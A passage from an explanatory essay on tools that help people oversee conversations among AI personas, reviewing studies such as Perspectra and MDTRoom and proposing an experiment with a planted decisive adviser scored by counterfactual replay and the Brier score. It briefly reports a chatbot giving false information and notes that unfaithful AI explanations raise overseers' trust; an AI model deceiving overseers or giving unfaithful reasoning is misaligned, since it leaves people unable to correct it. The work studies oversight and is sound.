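| Wrong verdicts by the overseer | 24 | 26 |

In this invented case, the overseer trusts the committee more with the display but no longer distinguishes sound decisions from unsound ones, approving 90% of each. The number of wrong verdicts barely changes, but more than twice as many unsound decisions go ahead. Researchers who surveyed overseers only about trust would consider the display a success.

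Karny and colleagues cite earlier research in which even unfaithful explanations made people trust an AI system more. In other work they cite, people's trust in a model's written reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, not on the quality of the reasoning. An attractive chart of personas could also increase trust without being accurate.

Sometimes a display should reduce trust. One participant in *Neural Transparency* had asked for a truthful chatbot, but the chart indicated that truthfulness wasn't a priority, and the chatbot then gave false information.

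### Quality of thought

A display can also change how carefully people think about a conversation. In the Perspectra study, participants developed one proposal with the threaded forum and its argument map and another in an ordinary group chat, spending 30 minutes on each and thinking aloud as they worked. Liu and colleagues found more signs of critical thinking with Perspectra, including analysing arguments, drawing inferences and evaluating claims. Participants also revised their Perspectra proposals more often and improved them more.

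GPT-5 compared each proposal's first and final versions ten times, scoring the improvement each time, and the researchers averaged the scores. To check the model, two researchers rated ten pairs of proposals and agreed with it reasonably well (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they had chosen the five pairs GPT-5 scored highest and the five it scored lowest, which are easier to agree on than the pairs in between.

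The study can't show that the argument map caused the improvement, because Perspectra also let people choose which experts to question and follow several threads at once. Its agents also chose between moves such as claiming and rebutting, while the group-chat agents did not. The instructions asked participants to try every feature at least once, which may explain some of their activity.

Nine of the 12 clinicians said that with the transcript, they had read the specialists' reasoning first and then looked for the patient data behind it. With MDTRoom, they started with the data, especially items the specialists disagreed about, and formed their own view before reading the arguments. Reading the data first could protect an overseer from being persuaded by whichever persona writes best.

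Seven of the clinicians also described a habit of starting with a diagnosis in mind and opening the cards of specialists who agreed or disagreed with it. Reading the specialists who disagree is a good way to test a diagnosis, but reading mostly those who agree would make a mistaken one seem better supported. The interviews don't show how often each happened.

MDTRoom reduced mental demand from 5.42 to 3.83 out of 7, and clinicians said they were more willing to explore the debate beyond what the task required. They may have used the effort they saved on reading to judge the case. However, they rated their own performance 4.67 with both versions.

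### A test with a known influential persona

None of the seven studies in the table at the start planted a persona with a known influence on a decision and tested whether overseers could identify that persona. Such a study would need conversations in which the cause of the decision is known, a plain transcript for comparison, and measures of overseers' accuracy, time and confidence.

The researchers could try to make one persona decisive by giving it information that should settle the decision. In a version of the night-light case, only the Sceptic could open the test file. The Lawyer would speak last and for longer than the Sceptic, and the Chair would credit the Lawyer. An overseer who judged influence by speaking time, order or credit would wrongly choose the Lawyer instead of the Sceptic.

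Planting the information doesn't guarantee that it caused the decision, so the researchers would have to check by counterfactual replay. They might keep a conversation only if the Chair holds the release in about 90% of re-runs with the Sceptic's message and 10% without it, while removing the Lawyer's message makes little difference. They should also include conversations where either of two advisers' messages would be enough to produce the decision, and others where the Chair would make the same decision whatever the advisers wrote, so that participants don't learn to assume that exactly one adviser is always responsible.

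Each participant would see some conversations as a plain transcript with names and a search box, and others with a display. No one would see the same conversation twice. A third version should show the display's measurements in a simple table next to the transcript. If a graph of belief probes helps no more than the table, the benefit comes from the measurements, not the drawing. The researchers should leave out the replay results they used to establish the cause, because a display that included them would reveal the answer.

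The question has to specify the sense of influence, for example: "Without whose message would the company probably have released the lamp?" Participants could choose an adviser, "either of two would have been enough" or "none of them". They would also say how likely their answer was to be right, as a probability c. The researchers could score this with the Brier score,

(c − x)²,

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose a participant is right 60% of the time. If they always claim to be 90% sure, their average score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If they always say 60%, it is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The score would therefore show whether a display makes people surer than they should be. Time matters only alongside accuracy, since a display that produces quick wrong answers is no help.

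Tests should include some misleading displays, because displays would sometimes be misleading in practice. For example, a belief graph from a single run may show an arrow that is due to chance. If people given the graph do worse than people given the transcript when the graph is misleading, they are relying on the graph too much.

The study would have to be larger than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 75%, it would need about 150 independent answers for each version. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the actual number would be higher.

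After each answer, the researchers could reveal that the chosen adviser's message was false and ask whether the decision should stand. In the original night-light case, a participant who chose the Lawyer should still keep the lamp off the market, because the Sceptic also found the gap. This would test whether identifying an influential persona helps people decide when to overrule the system.
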